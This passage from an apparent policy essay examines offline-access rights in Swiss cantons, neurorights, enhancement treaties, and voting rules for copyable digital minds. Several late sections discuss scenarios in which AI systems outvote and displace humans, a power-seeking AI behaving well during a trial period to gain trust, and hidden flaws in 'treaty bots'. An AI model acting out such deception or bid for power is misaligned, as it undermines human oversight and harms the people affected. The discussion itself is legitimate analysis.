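Geneva already had a directive that public services be available both online and offline, so article 21A mostly gave an existing policy a higher legal status. The Canton de Genève cites the article when it explains that it keeps physical access alongside more than 150 online procedures, and a 2025 presentation by the canton lists offline life among the aims of its digital policy.

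No court seems to have applied the right yet. Pascal Verniory, a lawyer in Geneva's computing department, warned the committee that legislators could openly flout the constitution because nobody checks whether laws comply with it. A Socialist member disagreed, and Geneva does have a constitutional court that can strike down cantonal laws. A resident could therefore challenge a law that made a procedure available only online, but she would have to persuade the judges that the right to an offline life covers that procedure.

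### Zurich's stronger version

In Zurich the Pirate Party needed 6,000 signatures to force a vote and collected more than 9,800. The cantonal parliament then wrote a milder counter-proposal, and citizens voted on both texts on 30 November 2025. Zug and Vaud voted the same day on voting rights for people under guardianship. The Kantonsrat Zürich's *Beschluss des Kantonsrates über die kantonale Volksinitiative* (2025) sets the two Zurich texts side by side.

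| | Geneva and Neuchâtel | Zurich initiative | Zurich counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living offline | Right to an offline life | Right to an offline life | Right to use state services without going online, but the law may make exceptions |
| Automated decisions | Not mentioned | Right not to be judged by a machine | As a rule, a person and not an algorithm alone takes decisions that restrict fundamental rights |
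| Surveillance | Not mentioned | Right not to be monitored, measured or analysed | Right in principle not to be permanently monitored, measured or analysed |
| Result | About 94% and 91.51% yes | 74.61% no | 55.63% no |

The wording on offline life is the same in all three cantons, yet officials drew opposite conclusions about its cost. Neuchâtel's committee expected no new spending. Zurich's government, in the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Beschluss des Kantonsrates über die kantonale Volksinitiative* (2024), predicted that the canton would have to maintain parallel systems in practically every area. It gave examples:

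- Passengers on Zurich's public transport would have to be able to check timetables and buy tickets offline.
- Students would have to be able to enrol, register for exams and get course materials without the internet.
- The canton could no longer make lawyers file documents electronically or make arms dealers report to the police online.
- People applying for building permits or lottery grants could again insist on paper.

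The canton could limit the right if it had a good enough reason. For example, schools could still teach pupils to use computers, because children benefit from learning this. But the government thought that saving money would rarely be enough, so the canton could not avoid its duty just by showing that a counter was expensive.

These are fair points about workability, but Zurich's cantonal government was inconsistent about how much would change. Early in its report, it said that the initiative went too far only "in a small area", namely online-only procedures in higher education. It expected considerable extra costs but gave no figures, saying that nobody could estimate them reliably until legislators had settled the details.

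### Being judged by a machine

The Zurich government took the right not to be judged by a machine to cover only decisions that an algorithm makes with no human involvement and that affect someone's fundamental rights. Under this reading, software could still recommend a decision for an official to sign. An official who signed 200 decisions in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each, and might approve almost everything the software suggested. The counter-proposal would also have allowed this, because it ruled out only decisions made by an algorithm alone.

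The government also argued that the canton was already working towards this right by preparing a public register of the algorithms its offices use. Someone applying for a benefit could learn from the register that software had assessed their application, but the register would not entitle them to a decision by a person.

### How a voluntary service becomes compulsory

A technology can become necessary without anyone deciding to force it on people. With public services, it usually happens in steps:

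1. An office puts a form online and keeps its counter open, so nobody has to change.
2. Most people switch because the online form is quicker. In its 2025 review the Canton de Genève counted 191 online procedures, and in fields such as construction and education more than 95 per cent of use was online.
3. The counter's rent and wages stay the same while fewer people come, so each visit costs more.
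4. The office shortens its opening hours. Visits become less convenient, and some people who preferred the counter give up on it.
5. The office reorganises its work around the online form. Some Geneva offices already depend on the automation that online forms make possible. A paper form then becomes an exception that somebody has to type in.
6. The office closes the counter, or legislators make the online form compulsory. Zurich's building law, as revised from January 2026, requires everyone involved in a permit procedure to take part electronically, including private individuals.

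Suppose a counter costs 300,000 francs a year however many people use it, plus 10 francs for each visit. The office will close it once the average visit costs more than 50 francs. With *n* visits a year, the average cost is 300,000 ÷ *n* + 10, which passes 50 francs when there are fewer than 7,500 visits. The counter starts with 30,000 visits a year and loses a fifth of them every year. (All these figures are invented.)

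| Years since the online form began | Visits | Cost per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 20 francs |
| 2 | 19,200 | 26 francs |
| 4 | 12,288 | 34 francs |
| 6 | 7,864 | 48 francs |
| 7 | 6,291 | 58 francs |

The counter closes after seven years, although people still visit it more than 6,000 times a year. Everyone who switched away from it saved a trip, but perhaps none of them wanted it to close.

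An offline right would keep the counter open by making the canton continue to pay for it. In a canton of 500,000 people, this would cost each resident about 73 centimes a year. A hundred such counters would cost each resident about 73 francs a year, so the Zurich government was right to worry about how many services the right would cover.

But if five offices in the same position shared one counter, it would have about 31,500 visits a year, and each visit would cost just under 20 francs, slightly less than at the start. A clerk could fill in the online forms for visitors. This would meet the Zurich government's definition of the right as access to public services without having to use the internet. The clerk would need to know five offices' rules, which might mean more training or higher pay. The arrangement would still not satisfy someone who objected to the state storing her data on computers.

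### Why two cantons agreed and Zurich refused

The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024) reports that 40,817 people in Neuchâtel voted yes and 3,789 voted no, on a turnout of 28.74 per cent. Only about a quarter of the electorate voted for the right, but almost nobody campaigned against it. The EDU, a small Christian party, was the only party to recommend a no vote, and it objected to putting digital integrity on a level with physical integrity. The canton's government warned that the constitutional article might raise false hopes and give people a false sense of security, but said it did not oppose the idea.

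In Zurich, parliament rejected the initiative by 170 votes to 5. It backed the counter-proposal by 100 to 75, according to the University of Fribourg. The Green Liberals supported the counter-proposal because they thought the state could put digital services first without excluding anyone (GLP Kanton Zürich's *Gegenvorschlag zur Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025)). The government opposed both texts. In its campaign slides, Kanton Zürich's *Kantonale Volksabstimmung* (2025), it called the counter-proposal too weak and warned of false promises, because people hoped for protection from private companies that the canton could not provide.

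The initiative's strictness may explain why it did so badly. Asked which text they would prefer if both passed, 72 per cent of voters chose the counter-proposal. But strictness does not explain the defeat of the counter-proposal, which protected offline access less firmly than the articles that passed easily in Geneva and Neuchâtel. The opposition of Zurich's government and the prospect of higher costs probably mattered more. People readily agreed to a right when it seemed to cost nothing, as with the official recognition of sign languages. However, the cantons also differ in language and politics, and three votes are too few to separate these influences.

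Each of the votes also covered issues other than living offline. A Geneva voter who cared about stolen data but had never thought about counters would have voted yes, and a Zurich voter who wanted to keep the counters but also wanted to let the police analyse data might have voted no.

Nobody seems to have asked voters whether they expected to need an offline service themselves. Figures for the European Union, which Switzerland has not joined, give a rough idea of how many people might need one. According to Prajapati (2026), in *The EU is digital by default, but human by right*, about 4 per cent of Europeans have never been online. Among Germans aged 65 to 74, the share is about a tenth. If Switzerland is similar, nearly all of the 44 per cent who supported Zurich's counter-proposal were internet users. They may have been thinking of their parents, their own old age or their privacy.

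A much larger group uses the internet but struggles with it. Eurostat found that 40 per cent of Europeans lacked basic digital skills in 2025. Having basic skills means being able to do at least one simple task in each of five areas, such as finding information and staying safe online. The share with basic skills ranged from 32 per cent in Romania to 84 per cent in the Netherlands. Since 93 per cent of Europeans went online every week, at least 33 per cent must have gone online weekly without basic skills. These people have the most to lose when a counter closes, but they may not realise it until they come to a form they cannot complete.

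### Denmark, Spain and the European Union

Denmark makes online self-service compulsory in many areas but exempts people who cannot manage it. Since 2023, according to Prajapati, anyone exempt from Digital Post, the system for official letters, has also been exempt from many online services and entitled to an alternative. Exempting people on request costs much less than keeping every counter open for everyone, and it works for older people who have never owned a computer. Someone who could use a smartphone but refuses to might not qualify.

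The EU has protected refusal more directly, but only for one product. By 24 December 2026 every member state must offer its citizens a digital identity wallet, an app for proving who they are. EU law makes the wallet voluntary and forbids anyone to disadvantage people who do not use it. But a public office could comply by offering a website with a password, so the rule does not guarantee contact with a human being or any route for someone without a computer.

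Cash may soon have stronger protection in the euro area. In July 2026 the European Parliament voted to open negotiations on a digital euro, an electronic form of central bank money. Parliament's position would require governments to keep cash accessible and stop businesses from refusing it. Governments would also have to monitor whether people can get cash, especially those who are old, poor or without a bank account. Negotiators hoped to finish by the end of the year.

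Cash is also useful to people who normally pay by phone. When the power failed across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, cash machines shut down and electronic payments were unreliable, so people already carrying banknotes were better off. The majority therefore has its own reason to keep cash available, apart from any concern for people who refuse cards.

Spain's law grew out of a petition that Carlos San Juan, a retired doctor of 78, launched in 2022 because his bank offered so little service at the counter. More than 600,000 people signed it. Campaigners wanted a legal guarantee, but the banks offered a voluntary code. In December 2025 the law gave customers of large companies the right to ask to speak to a person. It does not cover the state, whereas Geneva's article binds only public authorities.

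### What an offline right could do for decliners

People who decline enhancement would do better under Geneva's rule than under Denmark's. Geneva gives everyone the right without requiring a reason. A Danish-style exemption would require a decliner to say she could not cope without an implant or an AI assistant. An enhanced majority that reasoned like Wikler could then use her application as evidence that she needed a guardian.

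The right would also need to cover private companies to be of much use to someone who declines enhancement. In Geneva, she could pay her taxes at a counter, but her employer could still require her to use an AI assistant, and her bank could still offer only loans with hundred-clause contracts. Legislators can impose duties on companies too, as Spain has done, but Spain only requires them to provide a person to talk to.

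Someone who refuses the internet usually needs the same service as everyone else, delivered differently. For example, a clerk can type a permit applicant's answers into the form. Someone who refused enhancement could also have trouble understanding the decision itself. The bookkeeper could use an offline right to get the draft of her county's new property tax on paper, but the draft would still run to thousands of pages, and public comment would still close within a week. She would need a longer deadline or a clerk with a duty to explain the draft, and the articles in Geneva and Neuchâtel mention neither.

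## Laws proposed to protect unenhanced people

No country has passed a law written for people who decline cognitive enhancement. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several rules that would ban enhancements, protect people who refuse them, or limit the votes of beings who could outnumber unenhanced people. Someone would have to enforce any of these rules, perhaps long after unenhanced people have lost the power to demand it.

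### A treaty against inheritable changes

One way to protect unenhanced people is to stop anyone from becoming much more able than they are. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) proposes a treaty that would apply this approach to genetic enhancement. Member states would have to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm with deliberate genetic changes that later generations would inherit. They would also have to supervise fertility clinics and embryo laboratories, and could not opt out of particular articles.

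The three lawyers feared that genetically enhanced people would see everyone else as inferior, "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary people might attack first to protect themselves. They wanted the ban in place before the technology arrived, so that anyone who wished to alter the species would first have to persuade a body representing the whole world. They saw the United Nations as the only candidate.

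Blackford (2005), in *Proteus, meet Leviathan*, would forbid creating beings who cannot share empathy with everyone else, but would leave most enhancement legal. He thinks genocide is a serious risk only if people create such beings or use enhancement very unwisely. But he accepts that too large a gap in ability between enhanced and unenhanced people could make it harder for them to live together.

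Hughes (2004), in *Humanism for personhood*, rejects the basis of the treaty, which is Annas and colleagues' view that human rights come from membership of the human species. Hughes bases these rights on the capacity for thought, feeling and conscience. A genetically modified child would have that capacity, but someone could use a species-based theory to argue that she had no human rights. Unenhanced people would have rights under either theory, though Hughes's leaves more room for post-persons to claim additional rights because of their greater capacities.

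The treaty would be hard to enforce. An international commission would publicly denounce violators, and national courts would prosecute them. Gregory Stock, who favours genetic enhancement, objected that every country would have an economic reason to leave the treaty and capture the market. If 10,000 couples a year each paid $100,000 for treatment in the one country that allowed it, that country would earn $1 billion a year. Other governments would also worry about falling behind as the children grew up, so each departure would give the rest another reason to leave.

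Governments could not agree even on a treaty against cloning babies, though nearly all of them condemned the practice. France and Germany proposed one at the UN, but in November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks for two years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*. The main dispute was over whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well. In February 2005 the committee settled for a non-binding declaration. McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning* reports that one diplomat described its wording as intentionally ambiguous.

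The Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998* describes a convention that prohibits both inheritable genetic changes and the use of gene therapy to enhance a living person. Some European countries have ratified the convention and are bound by it, but Britain and Germany have not. A government can also act alone, as China did in 2019 when a court jailed the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he produced the first babies from edited embryos.

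Even if every country obeyed the treaty, much of the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people would remain. Choosing among embryos does not alter their genes, so companies could still rank them by predicted IQ. The treaty also does not cover implants, drugs or AI systems.

### Brain data in Chile and UNESCO's guidance

Other laws leave enhancement legal and protect the individual's mind. In October 2021, Chile's Congress amended the constitution to give special protection to "brain activity" and the information derived from it (ArentFox Schiff, *Neural Rights*). Supporters call such protections neurorights.

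Guido Girardi, a former senator who had proposed the amendment, later sued Emotiv, an American company whose headset records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for him, the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported. The judges held that Emotiv had violated his mental integrity and privacy by storing his brain data, and ordered the company to delete it. They also told the public health institute and the customs service to make sure the headset complied with the law. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the health authority concluded in 2024 that the headset fell outside the ordinary rules for medical devices.

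Girardi won as a user of the technology. Someone who refuses to wear a headset has no recordings for a company to delete, so the ruling does little for her unless an employer makes her wear one. She would also have to bring her own case, probably with less legal knowledge than Girardi, a former senator.

In November 2025 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted global guidance on neurotechnology, including its use for human enhancement. The guidance is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) lists freedom of thought among the guidance's principles, meaning that people keep control over their own minds and bodies.

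UNESCO's guidance on neurotechnology warns employers not to monitor workers' mental activity without explicit consent, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. Consent is weak protection at work. If 90 of a warehouse's 100 workers agree to wear a brain-monitoring headset, managers may suspect the other ten of having something to hide.

UNESCO urges governments to ban the non-therapeutic use of neurotechnology in young people, which could help families that decline enhancement. Under such a ban, a child whose parents would have refused a memory implant would not fall behind for that reason, because her classmates would not have one either. She could decide for herself as an adult. The advice does not cover genetic selection, which parents have to choose before a child is born.

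### A right to refuse without penalty

Swiss voters considered a rule much closer to what people who decline enhancement would need. During the coronavirus pandemic, opponents of compulsory vaccination launched a popular initiative. The Swiss government's *Initiative ‘For freedom and physical integrity’* explains that authorities would have needed a person's consent before interfering with their body or mind, and could not have penalised or disadvantaged anyone who refused. About 74 per cent of voters rejected the initiative on 9 June 2024.

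The text did not mention vaccines, and the government thought it would apply to anything the authorities did that involved physical contact or affected someone's mental state, including some police work and criminal penalties. For example, a suspect might have argued that he had not consented to a search. Legislators could avoid this problem by protecting only people who refuse to have their memory, attention or reasoning enhanced.

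It would be difficult to define "disadvantage" in a law against disadvantaging people who decline cognitive enhancement. Such a law would prevent a city from advertising for permit clerks with memory implants. But suppose the city instead required each clerk to process 40 applications a day, and unenhanced clerks averaged 15. Hardly any unenhanced applicant would get the job, even though the city had not penalised anyone for refusing an implant.

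American employment law offers a partial answer. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that if an employer's hiring requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants, the employer had to show that the requirements were related to the job. Under a similar rule, the city would have to show why it needed 40 applications a day. If it could, unenhanced applicants would still be turned away, but the city could not set the target merely to keep them out.

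A right to refuse enhancement might last because enhanced people would want it too. Someone with one implant may not want the next model, or may want the current one removed. Without the right, an employer could require that person to upgrade, just as it could require an unenhanced person to get a first implant. Legislators would therefore have a reason to keep the right even if few people declined enhancement altogether.

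### When voters can make copies of themselves

Unenhanced people could also lose elections to digital minds, which are minds that run on computers, whether AI systems or emulations of human brains. No country lets digital minds vote, and people disagree about whether any could deserve to. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that today's AI systems are unlikely to be conscious and that granting them personhood would be disastrous. Since 2022, legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal status. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) calls these bills premature and notes that some scholars think legal status could help hold advanced AI systems accountable.

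Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly. If each copy had a vote, digital minds could soon control taxes, welfare and property law. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story in which robots gain legal rights, become the majority of voters and gradually replace farms with solar panels, until most people starve even though nobody set out to kill them.

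Suppose a country has one million human citizens, and a digital mind makes two million copies of itself. If every mind gets one vote, the original and its copies have about two-thirds of the votes. They start out identical, so they will probably vote alike, and whoever paid for the hardware may in effect control the government.

| Rule | What the human citizens get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
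| One vote for every mind | 33.3% of the votes | The copies win whenever they agree |
| No vote for digital minds | All the votes | Two million minds have no say in the laws they live under |
| One vote shared by a mind and its copies | 99.9999% of the votes | A company can create new minds instead of copies |
| 40 of 100 seats reserved for humans | 40% of the seats | The other 60 members can still pass ordinary laws |
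| A human veto over new laws | Power to block any law | Humans cannot pass a law on their own |

Denying the copies the vote is the simplest rule, but it is hard to justify if they can reason and suffer as people do. It also leaves them other kinds of power. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can split up, so a legislature could let AI systems own property without letting them vote. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes corporations that people own and AI systems run. If such corporations became very rich, they could spend their profits on lobbying, and citizens could have little influence even if only they could vote.

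Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind might have to share its one vote with its copies. They think people would accept this rule if humans could duplicate at will. If about two million copies shared a vote, each would have about one two-millionth of it, so making copies wouldn't help anyone win an election. But a company could train 1,000,001 slightly different minds and claim a vote for each, giving it a majority over a million other voters. Arbel and colleagues explain that AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and that what looks like one agent may be a group running on several models. Election officials would struggle to tell which were copies.

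Making copies of a person share one vote would become less fair with time, because two copies that had lived apart for twenty years might differ as much as adult twins, who each get a vote. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the one-person-one-vote rule or regulate the creation of such minds.

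Reserved seats would let everyone vote while guaranteeing unenhanced people part of the legislature. With 40 of 100 seats, they could block constitutional amendments that needed a two-thirds majority, but not a tax increase that needed only a simple majority. New Zealand's experience suggests that the number of seats and who can change it both matter. Its parliament created four seats for Māori voters in 1867, far fewer than their share of the population justified, and kept the number at four for more than a century. A simple majority in parliament could still abolish the seats.

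A veto would let humans block laws they opposed, but it could cause deadlock. Under Cyprus's constitution of 1960, tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek and the Turkish Cypriot members of parliament. The two sides soon deadlocked over taxes, and their power-sharing collapsed in 1963. A veto also cannot prevent harm that requires no new law. If demand from data centres raised the price of land, humans might need a law limiting data centres, and digital legislators could refuse to pass it.

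People who decline enhancement would get only a small part of any power reserved for humans. If they were 200,000 of the million citizens, they would elect about 8 of the 40 human members, and enhanced people would elect the other 32. Legislators could reserve seats for unenhanced people, but officials would then need a register of who was enhanced, and a hostile government could use it to single out unenhanced people's savings.

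Laws protecting unenhanced people would also have to survive after digital minds became more powerful than people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing digital minds so that a large majority want to protect humans' rights and would design later minds to want the same. Critics could object that this manufactures consent, as parents would if they engineered a child's wishes before birth. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, because it has no natural ones. But programmers would also need to confirm that a mind has the preferences they intended, and they have no reliable way to do this yet.

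Shulman and Bostrom also expect the protection to be cheap for digital minds. If the economy grew 100,000-fold, humans with only 0.01 per cent of it would have ten times as much as the whole world has today. Digital minds could easily afford this, but they might still refuse. Vaud's voters refused to give people under guardianship the vote, although they would have lost little by doing so.

### Hughes's case for admitting machine minds slowly

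In 2004 Hughes wanted citizenship for all persons, "ape, human, posthuman, or machine". By October 2026 he had become much more cautious about machines and was calling for a "conservative immigration policy" towards them. Democratic governments would decide whether AI systems with wills of their own should emerge at all. If they did, officials would examine the systems' values and behaviour and expand their legal status as they earned trust. He thinks machine minds could be so unlike any evolved mind that a cognitively enhanced elephant would be far more likely to fit into human society.

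Admitting digital voters slowly would give people time, but perhaps less than it seems. Suppose the country with one million human citizens admits digital voters equal to 1 per cent of its electorate each year, and the human population stays the same. Digital voters would become the majority after 70 years. But if 40 per cent of humans wanted faster admission and every digital voter agreed with them, they could change the law after 19 years, when about 208,000 digital voters and 400,000 humans would outnumber the other 600,000 humans.

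Officials would also find it hard to judge whether an AI system had earned trust, because a system seeking power would have as much reason to behave well during the trial period as one that respected people. Once many such systems could vote, a government would find it much harder to revoke their status than to refuse it in the first place.

Hughes expects enhanced and unenhanced people to make these decisions together through the democratic state. His policy would temporarily keep machines from outnumbering people who decline enhancement, but enhanced people who wanted to admit machines faster could still outvote those who decline.

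### AI advocates and the people who supply them

Unenhanced people could also use AI systems to defend themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest guardian AIs that would help people judge arguments made by other AI systems. For a bookkeeper whose county is rewriting its property tax, such an AI could propose an amendment to the clause that raises her bill and answer the developers' objections before public comment closes. This would restore much of her agency, but not her bargaining power.

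The bookkeeper refuses to use an AI assistant, so someone else would have to operate the AI advocate for her. A public office could operate it and have a clerk explain the results to her, as in supported decision-making, but she would then depend on the office and on the company that supplied the software. That company might also work for the developers, or change the advocate without telling anyone.

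Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that even when an AI system is honest, people may find this hard to verify. They describe the same difficulty with "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement between two parties who distrust each other. If the parties build the bot together, the more skilled one can hide a flaw in it. Having the less skilled party build it alone and the other inspect it reduces that risk, but the builder may not be able to make a good enough bot. Unenhanced people would probably be the less skilled party, so they would need experts they trusted to check the system, and some of those experts might be enhanced.

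A second advocate would help if it made different mistakes from the first. Suppose a draft law contains 200 clauses that would harm unenhanced residents, and each advocate misses 5 per cent of them, or 10 clauses. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25 per cent of the clauses, or half a clause on average. The second advocate adds nothing if both run on the same company's model and miss the same 10 clauses.

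The bookkeeper can check some advice herself. If the advocate predicts that her yearly tax will rise from $2,400 to $3,100, she can compare that figure with her next bill. Residents who recorded such predictions would learn which advocates to trust, although by then the county would already have passed the tax.

Paying for AI advocates with public money would create another kind of dependence, on the government. In 1996 the US Congress barred legal aid organisations that accepted its funding from bringing class actions, in which one lawsuit represents many people. Officials who kept losing arguments to AI advocates could restrict them in the same way. Legislators could make this harder by setting up an independent fund, perhaps paid for by a token tax, and letting each person choose a supplier. They could also forbid suppliers to act for both sides, as rules for lawyers generally do. But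 a later majority could repeal these protections unless they were in the constitution.

### Whether human control would include unenhanced people

In late 2026, several politicians and writers demanded that humans keep control of AI. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to ensure this. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The next day Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warned that machines could soon take over key decisions across global society.

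An agreement that kept AI systems under human control would benefit unenhanced people, because they could not take part in governing a country run by AI. But enhanced people are also human, so ten enhanced officials could satisfy the agreement by overseeing every important AI system in a country without consulting anyone who had declined enhancement. The requirement could even strengthen enhanced people's claim to power. People with better memories and faster reasoning might be better at spotting a system's mistakes, so a government could cite safety as a reason to give oversight jobs only to people with implants.

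Hoel and Aguirre recommend control by human beings rather than companies or machines, registration of AI systems, and readable decisions. Readable decisions would help decliners most if the law required them to be understandable to unenhanced adults. For example, before an agency used a system to decide benefit claims, a regulator could show the system's explanations to fifty unenhanced adults and ask them why each applicant had been refused. If fewer than forty could answer correctly, the agency would have to improve the explanations.

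The G20 has no court, and its declarations do not bind its members, so each government would decide for itself whether to comply with the compact. Governments competing over AI would have the same reason to abandon it that Stock saw for abandoning a ban on genetic enhancement. National parliaments could write the principles into law and add that no oversight job may require an implant. If unenhanced overseers missed errors that enhanced ones would catch, a panel could include both. Nearly all voters are still unenhanced, so they could demand such a law now without needing the support of enhanced voters.
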